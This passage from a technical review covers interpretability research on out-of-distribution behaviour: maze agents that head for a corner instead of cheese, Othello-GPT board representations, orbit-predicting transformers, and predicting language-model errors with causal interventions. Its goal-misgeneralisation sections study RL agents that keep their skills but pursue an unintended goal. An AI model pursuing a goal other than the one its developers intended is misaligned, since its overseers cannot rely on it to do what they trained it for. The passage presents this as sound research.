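Knutson and colleagues suggest that DT-Net's failure on loops may be a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable on OOD inputs but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. For example, it might walk efficiently to the wrong place, whereas an agent that keeps walking into walls has lost a capability. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in agents trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to reward.

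Their formal definition requires that the agent earn low reward in the new environment and that its movements be more probable, on average, under a mixture of reward-seeking policies than under a mixture of policies without goals. Both conditions concern behaviour, so the definition doesn't specify what happens inside the network.

In the best-known experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze. When they placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. It could still navigate new mazes, so poor navigation did not explain the failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the idea for the experiment to a 2019 proposal by Hubinger.

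Agents trained with the cheese at random positions in a larger region around the corner reached randomly placed cheese more often, but location still influenced them until the region was quite large. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been, and usually ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced this failure.

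When the cheese is always in the corner, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" fit the training data equally well. If the cheese's position varies within a larger region, "go to the cheese" fits better, because the agent has to find the cheese within that region. But the agent still never has to look for cheese on the other side of the maze.

### What the cheese channels do

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of these agents, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. Its network is convolutional, meaning it applies small filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each with 16×16 activations.

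Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a point they call the decision square. The agent still reached the cheese in about 71% of them. Three questions about its internals are easy to confuse: whether the network represents the position of moved cheese, whether that representation influences the agent's actions, and whether it determines them.

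The network represents the cheese's position, at least in many mazes. Mini and colleagues identified by eye 11 channels whose activations followed the cheese, including channel 55, which had positive activations at the cheese's location wherever they placed it. A stricter test would use only mazes where the agent goes elsewhere, and measure how accurately the channels indicate the cheese's position.

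There is good causal evidence that the representation influences action. In 200 mazes, the team replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from a different maze (an interchange intervention). When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in only 11%. That it changed at all suggests that the channels also carry some other information.

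Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by raising a single activation in channel 55, out of 32,768 activations at that layer. The agent often walked towards the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this effect across all target squares, they took the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct route. On 13×13 mazes, this mean averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are per-step figures, not success rates. With a constant probability of 0.647 per step, the agent would complete a direct ten-step route only about 1% of the time.

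The representation only partly determines the agent's action. The agent was harder to redirect to squares far from its usual route to the corner. When the team inserted activations from a maze whose cheese was far from the corner, the agent could ignore that location, as it ignores real cheese there. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent better than editing all 11 channels, which suggests that the network has other, unidentified cheese-related circuits. How the network combines these signals with its tendency to head for the corner is still unknown.

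The channels that Mini and colleagues call goal representations may instead represent where the cheese is, which would explain their results at least as well. If an edit makes cheese appear to be in a new place, an agent that seeks cheese will go there without any change to its goal. They also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the same maze. Subtracting it made the agent less likely to head for the cheese, often with the same effect as hiding the cheese, but adding it had no effect. One would expect this if the vector mainly signals that cheese is present.

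When an agent goes to the wrong place, diagnosing the failure involves working out whether it had a wrong belief or a wrong goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probes a language model for its map and plans during a navigation task, so that researchers can judge its actions against its own beliefs. In the cheese agent, the information about the moved cheese is often correct halfway through the network, so at least some of the failures probably arise from how later layers use it.

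### Channel 121

A later analysis of the same agent looked for the problem in the last convolutional layer, shortly before the network chooses an action. The activations of channel 121 had a high total when the path to the cheese led up. When the cheese was in its training region, a total above 30 meant that the path almost certainly led up. When the cheese was elsewhere, a total above 30 was a much less reliable sign that the path led up, but the agent still went up about 95% of the time at decision squares.

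Channel 73 did the same for the direction right. The table covers decision squares where its total was above 30.

| Position of the cheese | Path to the cheese led right | Agent went right |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the training region | 98% | 98% |
| Outside the training region | 33% | 98% |

On familiar mazes, "the cheese is to the right" and "go right" describe this channel equally well. The two descriptions can be told apart only on unfamiliar mazes, where the channel mostly pointed along the route to the corner. The comparison probably overstates the difference between familiar and unfamiliar mazes, because decision squares in familiar mazes tend to be closer to both the cheese and the corner, and the analysis did not control for this.

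Ablating channel 121 (setting it to zero) raised the agent's success rate from 40% to 52% in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The agent starts at the bottom left, so it rarely needs to go up in these mazes. The result is good evidence that the channel pushes the agent upwards and that the push is often harmful there. It is weaker evidence that the channel explains goal misgeneralisation, since weakening almost any upward push might help when the cheese is at the bottom. It also does not explain why the channel becomes active on the route to the corner.

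### One goal or several tendencies

Agents trained with the cheese in the top-right square, or in the top-right 2×2 squares, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region at all, so it is reasonable to say that they learned to seek the corner. This is a poor description of the agent that Mini and colleagues studied, which usually reached the cheese and often stopped short when it headed for the corner instead.

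The agent's choices also depended on the maze in a fairly regular way. Mini and colleagues predicted them with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent reaches the cheese. The agent was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner, or close to the decision square in steps or in a straight line. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals that depend on context. In support, they added a vector that attracted the agent to the corner while subtracting the cheese vector, and found that each edit kept its effect.

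An agent with a single fixed preference could still choose differently in different mazes, for example if it valued both the cheese and closeness to the corner, and cared less about distant rewards. An effect of straight-line distance would be harder to explain this way, because only the number of steps affects how long the agent has to wait. But the evidence for a separate effect is weak. Straight-line distance is strongly correlated with the number of steps (0.886), and leaving it out reduced accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. Several context-dependent tendencies therefore seem a better description than a desire for the corner, though a more complicated single preference might predict the choices equally well.

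An agent can also have several tendencies and still choose fairly consistently. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find one coloured shape in a maze, or first one and then another. They then offered each agent pairs of objects it had never had to choose between. They gave each object a score s and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. In about 90% of held-out pairs, the fitted scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

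After training on a second goal, agents still favoured features of their first, even when the second goal lacked them. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Brown and Young could predict an agent's preferences from the sequence of its training goals, using a simple model with a few changing quantities that represent what the agent values. As with the bracket networks, such predictions need data from many similar agents.

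### Newer work on targets and plans

An agent with several goals may not have a separate set of channels for each goal. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes an agent trained to collect a blue key, a green key, a red key and a gem, in that order. In a test maze without locks, where any order would work, it went to the blue key first 93% of the time. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different strengths.

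Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go to the green key first in 94% of trials. According to the study, such an edit may redirect the agent through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. Setting activations to zero in chosen regions of the maze gives better evidence, because zero is within the normal range. The agent avoided those regions and went to the remaining one every time, although the paths were still open.

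*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The researchers used probes to find activations that represented the agent's planned moves, then edited those activations in levels with an obvious shortcut. The agent formed a worse plan and carried it out. This is stronger evidence than a change of direction alone, because the edit changed both the internal plan and the behaviour as the explanation predicted.

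## Othello and planetary orbits: internal state and performance on new tasks

The maze agent's activations often contained the cheese's true position even when the agent went elsewhere. Board games and planetary orbits allow stricter tests, because researchers know the complete state behind every input. Probes can read that state almost perfectly from some networks trained on such data. But similar networks have done badly when researchers fine-tuned them on new tasks that depend only on the state. Researchers therefore disagree about whether these networks have a world model, meaning an internal representation of the state and laws of the process that generated the data.

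### Reading a board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so working out the board from a list of moves requires tracking every flip.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. (This is not the Li who led the bracket study.) Each of the 60 playable squares was one token, and the training data never included the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

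To check whether the network had memorised games, the team retrained it without the games that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. The error rate was still only 0.02%. This is good evidence that the network had not memorised lists of moves, but weaker evidence about how it handles unfamiliar boards, because different openings can lead to the same position.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer. Probes with an extra layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%, while the same probes on an untrained network stayed near 26%. They concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

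Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to read each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view, and accuracy reached 99.6%. This encoding suits the task because it makes the rule for a legal move the same for both players. It also explains why the first linear probes failed. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. This is a form of XOR between whose disc it is and whose turn it is, which no weighted sum of those two features can compute.

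An accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the board, so both teams edited it. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their probe reported a different colour for one square. Nanda and colleagues only had to add a vector:

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the activation, v is the probe's direction for the new label, and α sets the size of the edit. They applied this edit at every layer in 1,000 test positions. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Without editing the activations, the network averaged 2.72 errors relative to the altered board. Adding the vector reduced the average to 0.10, about the same as the earlier method's 0.12. Erasing a disc gave an average of 0.02 errors.

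These edits are strong evidence that the encoded board affects the predicted moves. They also worked on boards that no legal game can reach. In those tests, the input was still an ordinary list of moves, but the later layers received an internal state that training could never have produced.

The network probably does not rely only on its internal board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues still found this when they required only the squares that make each move legal. However, editing the board in late positions reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the board still mattered there. They suggest that late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal, a simpler circuit makes a first guess and the board then refines it.

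### What a probe could score without tracking flips

The accuracy of a board probe is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the board is easy to guess. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with two reference points. The floor is the best score available from a chosen simple description of the input, and the ceiling is the best score available from the whole input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

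(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello, the simple description records who placed each disc and when, but does not account for flips. It gives a floor of 80%, compared with 46% for chance. The ceiling is 100% because the moves determine the board exactly.

| Labels for each square | Floor | Linear probe | Share of headroom | Nonlinear probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
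| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The linear black-and-white probe did worse than a method that ignores flips, so its accuracy isn't evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closed nearly all of the gap between that method and perfect accuracy, which supports the claim that the network represents the results of flips.

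The 45% for the nonlinear probe probably understates what the activations contain. Garg trained these probes on far fewer positions than the original study, whose best nonlinear probe was 98.3% accurate. Against the same floor, that accuracy would be about nine tenths of the headroom. The result also depends on the floor, which is 62% for a description containing only the square and the move number but would be above 80% for one that roughly guessed the flips.

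Such floors also affect how impressive published probes of language models look. In a study of whether Llama-2 represents the locations of places, Garg computed the floor from the spelling of the names alone. For places around the world, spelling explained 61% of the variance in location, and the probes explained 88% to 91%. For places in New York City, spelling explained 33% and the probes 22% to 36%, so those probes may be detecting little more than borough names and street numbers. Researchers also trained probes for whether a statement is true on comparisons of numbers and tested them on Spanish–English translations. The probes were 97% accurate, while a classifier trained on wording alone did no better than chance.

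Both reference points can move when the inputs change, so a lower probe score on OOD data doesn't necessarily mean the representation has got worse. Garg trained transformers to estimate an effect from several noisy studies and probed them for the studies' combined precision. In the OOD test, sampling noise accounted for much more of the variation between studies. The variance explained by the probe fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of headroom recovered rose from 78% to 82%. The information was therefore still present in the activations, even though the network's answers got worse. Its error had been within 3% of that of an ideal estimator that knew how much the true effects varied, but on the OOD data it was more than twice as large as that estimator's.

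### Rules for individual lines

The board edits show that the network uses the board, but they don't show how it gets from the board to legal moves. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for neurons that follow simple rules about the board. They fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to each neuron's activation. In one layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Under a typical rule, a neuron might switch on when one square is empty, the next one along a diagonal is "theirs" and the one after that is "mine".

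Replacing such neurons with the outputs of their trees left the network's accuracy high, but removing them or fixing them at their average reduced it sharply. The team also tested individual rules by ablating, for each square, the neurons for one pattern that makes a move there legal. They then compared the effect on positions with that pattern to the effect on positions where a different pattern made the same move legal.

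With the squares nearest the centre excluded, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the target positions and 8% of the controls, so the neurons are fairly specific to their patterns. But in the other 66% of target positions the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms must contribute.

The rule for legal moves in Othello is itself a list of line patterns, so these neurons don't show that the network has a collection of heuristics instead of the rule. A move in a corner is legal if, in any of three directions, one to six opposing discs lie between the corner and one of the player's own. That makes 18 patterns, and a network that had all of them would have the complete rule for that square. A network missing one of the longer patterns would fail only on boards where no other pattern made the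 move legal. Such boards are probably rare in random games, so a network could be missing a pattern and still have a very low average error.

The basic result holds across several model designs. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the same random games. All had error rates below 0.1%, and their internal representations were similar enough to align with one another. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. The size of this increase is hard to explain, because the second move is just another next-move prediction. Yuan and Søgaard present the task as a test of planning ahead, but playing a legal move requires no planning.

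### The inductive bias probe

Even if a network uses the board to predict moves, it may not use the board when it learns something else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate from limited data in one way rather than another. The probe fine-tunes copies of a network on many small datasets whose answers depend only on the true state, then compares the copies' predictions on other inputs.

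For a task with a finite number of states, the researchers give each state a random label, 0 or 1, in each dataset. They then compute two measures:

- R-IB, the bias towards respecting state, is the probability that two inputs with the same state get the same prediction.
- D-IB, the bias towards distinguishing state, is 1 minus the probability that two inputs with different states get the same prediction.

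Suppose a marker starts at position 1 on a line of five. The token R moves it one step right, L moves it one step left, and a third token leaves it in place. The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, and RR ends at position 3. Four fine-tuning datasets label positions 2 and 3 in the four possible ways: 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, and 1 and 1. The table gives the predictions of three imaginary networks, with one digit for each dataset.

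| The network groups inputs by | R | RRL | RR | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0011 | 0011 | 0101 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Legal next moves | 0011 | 0011 | 0011 | 1 | 0 |
| Last token | 0011 | 0101 | 0011 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The network that groups by legal moves can't separate positions 2 and 3, because all three tokens are legal at both. It still has a perfect R-IB, which is why both measures are needed. Even the network that tracks position has a D-IB of only 1/2, because two random labels agree half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

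### Lattice and Othello results

Vafa and colleagues tested networks on Othello and on this line of positions, which they call a lattice. They first trained several kinds of network to predict the next token, then fine-tuned each on 100 datasets of 100 examples. Every pretrained network's top prediction was legal at least 99% of the time. The table gives some of the rescaled scores, with the lattice set to five positions.

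| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, not pretrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Learning to predict legal Othello moves left the transformer's R-IB almost unchanged and lowered its D-IB. The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data, so a single pair of scores describes a network together with a fine-tuning procedure. With 10 examples per dataset instead of 100, the pretrained transformer's R-IB on Othello was 0.86 and its D-IB was 0.36. With 500 examples, they were 0.58 and 0.85.

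To find out what the networks were using instead of the state, the researchers split D-IB by whether two different states had the same legal next moves. For the Othello transformer, D-IB was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. All five kinds of network had a lower D-IB for states with the same legal moves, in both tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole Othello board, its boards were often wrong but still had the right legal moves. They conclude that the networks tend to group inputs by legal next moves.

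This is plausible, since the network is pretrained only to predict the next move. But states with the same legal moves may also be more alike in other ways. On the five-position lattice, positions 2, 3 and 4 share their legal moves and average 1.3 steps apart, while pairs with different legal moves average 2.3. A network that confused nearby positions could show the same gap.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on ordinary questions about the Othello board. Pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% on which colour had more discs, and from 86% to 97% on which half of the board held more black discs. Gains this large would be hard to explain if the network had learned nothing useful about the board.

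The study reports that networks with better inductive bias scores did better on these questions, with correlations of up to 0.97, but it omits the correlations' signs. Recalculating the correlations for accuracy from the published scores gives the same sizes, to within rounding, but negative signs, meaning that networks with better combined scores transferred worse. This pattern is mainly due to one untrained network with an extreme score. The published results therefore don't support the claim that the inductive bias probe predicts transfer.

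### Accurate orbits and a wrong force law

The best-known experiment in the study concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. On new systems its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of variance explained and 1 is perfect. They then asked whether the network had moved from predicting orbits, as Kepler did, to Newton's explanation of them. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

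F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict force vectors in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions elsewhere on the same orbits were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 9,000 systems, then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits the data. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of predictions. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The search returned Newton's law every time when applied to predictions from a simple comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

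Vafa and colleagues say that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weak because a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions and the five samples were drawn at random from the same test set. More likely, no simple formula fitted the predictions well, so the search returned whichever formula happened to fit each sample best.

The comparison method also had the advantage of receiving the masses directly. A network that receives only positions can't work out a planet's mass, m₁, because gravity pulls a heavier planet proportionally harder, so the planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. The researchers partly compensated by giving the network the true force at two points on each test orbit. But they also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths do depend on both masses, and still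 found a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/exp(r), so the missing mass can't fully explain the failure.

### Fitting an ellipse or computing a force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. Tokens start with random embeddings, so the network initially has no information that bins 3,000 and 3,001 are neighbours. In the trained network, Liu and colleagues could recover a bin's position from its embedding with an R² of only about 0.86. The embeddings preserved the large-scale layout but badly distorted small distances, which matters because gravitational force depends on distance.

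They measured how this map of positions develops on a simpler task, predicting points on sine waves:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

Here D is the number of training tokens and V is the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins makes the map's error about 2.5 times larger, and keeping the error constant would take about 2.2 times as much data. Fewer bins give a better map but less precise positions.

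A network that uses the coordinates directly as numbers doesn't need to learn a map. But small mistakes accumulate when it predicts from its own earlier predictions, and a predicted planet can fly off or fall into the sun. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to continue from slightly wrong ones. With a suitable amount of noise, these networks predicted orbits better than the best networks that used bins, at every amount of data tested.

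The number of earlier positions available to the network then determined which quantities linear probes could read from it most accurately. With 100 positions, the probes read the shape and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With two positions, they read the force with about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call the first kind of network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian networks predicted orbits more accurately.

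A standard approximation shows why two positions favour force:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path towards the sun. A network that receives only two positions has to work out the last term, which depends on acceleration, or force divided by mass. By the same equation, the horizontal and vertical parts of the force are each close to a weighted sum of the previous, current and next positions. A linear probe might therefore read them from any network that predicts the next position well and retains the other two. This can't explain all the probe results, because the probes also recovered the overall size of the force, which isn't a weighted sum of positions.

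Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with force-like representations would generalise better to radically different situations, but they report no OOD comparison. A heavier star would be an obvious test, because the central body had the same pull in every orbit in their data. Estimating acceleration takes three positions, so the two-position network can't work out how strongly a star pulls. It would have to use the pull it learned in training, and so should mispredict orbits around a heavier star. A network with a longer context could in principle estimate the pull from the orbit, if its training had included different stars. Force-like representations alone therefore don't guarantee better OOD behaviour.

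### Before and after fine-tuning

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment of Vafa and colleagues in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026). They suggest that fine-tuning damaged the representation it was meant to test. They compared several ways of predicting force on 50 test sets, in which settings such as the star's mass or the planet's initial velocity lay outside the pretraining range.

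| Method | Correlation with true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

A linear probe could recover much more information about force from the unchanged network than from the raw inputs. Full fine-tuning substantially changed the activations in the deeper layers, where speed and distance became harder to decode. The fine-tuning data probably contributed to this, because every star in them had the same mass, while the pretraining data covered a wide range of masses. This makes it hard to tell how much of the damage came from changing the weights and how much from the narrow data. A fair comparison would train the linear probe on the same narrow data.

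An error of 25% also falls well short of an exact law of gravity. Internò and colleagues found a 1/r² term when they fitted a formula to the probe's predictions, but the formula had other terms. They didn't edit the encoded force to see whether the predicted orbit changed, so their work has no equivalent of the Othello board edits.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. In simulations of exploding stars, the pretrained networks predicted the next state badly, and linear probes for energy had correlations of about 0.2 at best. Fine-tuning a whole network raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because the network learned the new task from the fine-tuning data. So neither success nor failure after fine-tuning shows whether the network had the information beforehand.

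The board probe and the inductive bias probe therefore don't contradict each other. The board probe, together with the edits, shows that a fixed network represents the board and uses it to predict moves. The inductive bias probe measures how a network extrapolates while its weights are changing. A network could have a perfect internal board and still do badly on both measures:

- Its activations also contain other information, such as which discs have just flipped. If fine-tuning picks up on this, two move lists that lead to the same board can get different predictions, which lowers R-IB.
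- The random labels treat two boards that differ in one square as completely unrelated. If the network represents a board as a sum of its squares, the activations for those boards will be very similar and fine-tuning will tend to give them the same label, which lowers D-IB.

The second problem doesn't arise in predicting which colour has more discs, because similar boards usually have the same majority colour. This may be why pretraining helped so much on that task. The Othello inductive bias test used only the first ten moves of a game, whereas the board probes covered whole games.

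One could separate these explanations by keeping the network's weights fixed and training only a linear readout on the same small datasets, once with a random label for each board and once with labels such as whether a particular square is "mine". If the readout did well only with the second kind of label, the random labels would be the main problem. If it did well with both while full fine-tuning did badly, the changes to the network would be the cause. Poor results with both would be better evidence that the board information is too mixed with other information for the network to generalise from a few examples.

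## Language models: predicting errors and testing circuits on changed prompts

Editing Othello-GPT's internal board changed the moves it predicted. Huang and colleagues used similar edits to predict whether a language model's answer to a new prompt is right. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Researchers usually can't inspect the training data of a model like this, so Huang and colleagues define a change of distribution relative to the task. They start with reference prompts that the model answers well, then change a detail that doesn't affect the logic of the task, such as the currency symbol in a question about prices. The changed prompts are out of distribution relative to the reference prompts, but the model may have seen similar text in training.

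### Locating a variable inside the model

The method starts with a causal model of the task, which a person usually has to propose. In the price task, a prompt might ask whether an item's price of $11 is between $2 and $6. The causal model has two intermediate variables, a lower-bound check and an upper-bound check. The first is true if the item costs more than the lower price, and the second is true if it costs less than the higher price. The answer is yes if both are true.

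The next step is to find where the language model stores each variable. A variable may be spread over many units, as a direction that combines their activations. Distributed alignment search looks for such directions. It learns a matrix Q, whose rows are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and uses it to combine the activations r from two prompts:

r(new) = (I − QᵀQ) r(base) + QᵀQ r(source)

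Multiplying an activation by QᵀQ keeps only the part along the chosen directions, and multiplying by I − QᵀQ keeps everything else. This is an interchange intervention on part of an activation, so the new activation has the source's value for the variable and the base's values for the rest.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and Q contains the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The base activation (5, 0) has a component of 3 along this direction, and the source activation (0, 5) has a component of 4. The formula gives (5.6, 0.8), which has the source's component along this direction and the base's component at right angles to it.

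The search adjusts Q until these swaps change the model's answers as the causal model predicts. Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of reference prompts that the model had answered correctly. They located the lower-bound check in layers 8 to 10 and the upper-bound check in layers 11 and 12, at the position of the item's price. Successful swaps are good evidence that the model uses these variables on the reference prompts, although a swap can create activations that the model would never produce by itself.

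### Testing the variable on a new prompt

Counterfactual simulation tests whether the located variables support the model's answer. Suppose a changed prompt asks whether an item costing £12 falls between £4 and £9, and the model wrongly answers yes. If the model reached this answer by its usual computation, its internal variables for both checks should be true. To test the upper-bound check, the researcher takes a reference prompt on which only that check fails and the model correctly answers no, such as the $11 item and the range from $2 to $6. The researcher then replaces the upper-bound variable from this prompt with the one from the £12 prompt.

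If the copied variable is true, the answer should change to yes. If the answer stays no, the upper-bound check was probably false when the model answered yes about the £12 item. In that case, something outside the usual computation produced the yes. The researcher repeats the test with many reference prompts for both the upper-bound and lower-bound checks, then averages the results. A low average predicts that the model's answer is wrong.

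A language model that wrongly computed the upper-bound check as true would pass this version of the test. Huang and colleagues also allow the researcher to take the variable's expected value from the prompt instead of from the model's answer. That could catch the mistake, but someone who can work out both checks from the prompt can also work out the right answer. The causal model may also be slightly wrong, because the language model seemed to answer no as soon as the lower-bound check failed, without using the upper-bound check.

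Value probing takes less compute because it doesn't run the model again for each reference prompt. The researcher trains a linear probe to read the variable's value from the located directions, using reference prompts that the model answered correctly. On a new prompt, the score is the probability the probe gives the most likely value. If the probe gives the upper-bound check a 55% chance of being true, the score is only 0.55, which suggests an error. The weakness is that a linear probe can give a value a very high probability even when the activation is unlike any it was trained on.

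### Ten changes to five tasks

Huang and colleagues tested these methods on five tasks and changed the prompts for each in two ways.

| Task | What the model has to do | Accuracy on reference prompts | Accuracy after each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range | Say whether a price is within a range | 96% | New currency symbol 91%, typos 80% |
| Indirect object | Pick the name that occurs only once | 98% | Chinese names 83%, reworded question 71% |
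| Cities | Name the country a city is in | 90% | Template in another language 86%, different examples 78% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 65% | New option labels 60%, misleading extra option 55% |
| Harry Potter | Obey an instruction not to answer questions about the books | 97% | Longer passages 96%, reworded question 92% |

They compared their methods with two older kinds of predictor. One is the model's confidence, measured by the average log-probability of its first output tokens or of the answer itself. The other is a probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones, for example by reading the activations at the last token of the prompt. Unlike counterfactual simulation and value probing, this kind of probe needs examples of the model's mistakes.

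The measure of success is AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As with the bracket networks, it is a ranking probability, here the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It doesn't depend on how common errors are, so a high value can still come with many false alarms when a model is nearly always right.

On the reference prompts, counterfactual simulation had no general advantage. In the price task, it scored at most 0.91, while the probe on the last prompt token scored 0.96. On the changed prompts, counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten cases and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over the older methods. The table gives one change for each task.

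| Change | Best confidence score | Probe on last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| City template in another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Reworded Harry Potter question | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The advantage in these scores could come from where the method looks or from how it uses what it finds. Another comparison helps separate them. Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of right-or-wrong probe on the located variables and on the rest of the activation, and the located variables gave better predictions for seven of the ten changes. The clearest exception was the reworded indirect-object question, where they scored 0.67 and the rest of the activation scored 0.75. With the new currency symbol, a probe on the located variables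 scored only 0.69, compared with 0.86 for counterfactual simulation. Finding the right place therefore usually helps, but testing what the variable does there can help much more.

Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence grew as the task got harder. In one version of the city task, the prompt gave two example cities from the same country and then asked about a city in a different country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and confidence predicted its errors as well as counterfactual simulation did, at 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score fell to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

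Locations where the swaps had stronger causal effects generally predicted errors better, but some in early layers had strong effects and still predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes the variables at these early locations easily, whether or not its final answer is right. The bridge entity in the two-step reasoning network was a variable of this kind.

### Arithmetic in digits and in words

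Counterfactual simulation needs a causal model of the task. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only a format in which the language model already does well. In the study, 13 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights attempted the same additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian. The models had probably seen all four formats in training.

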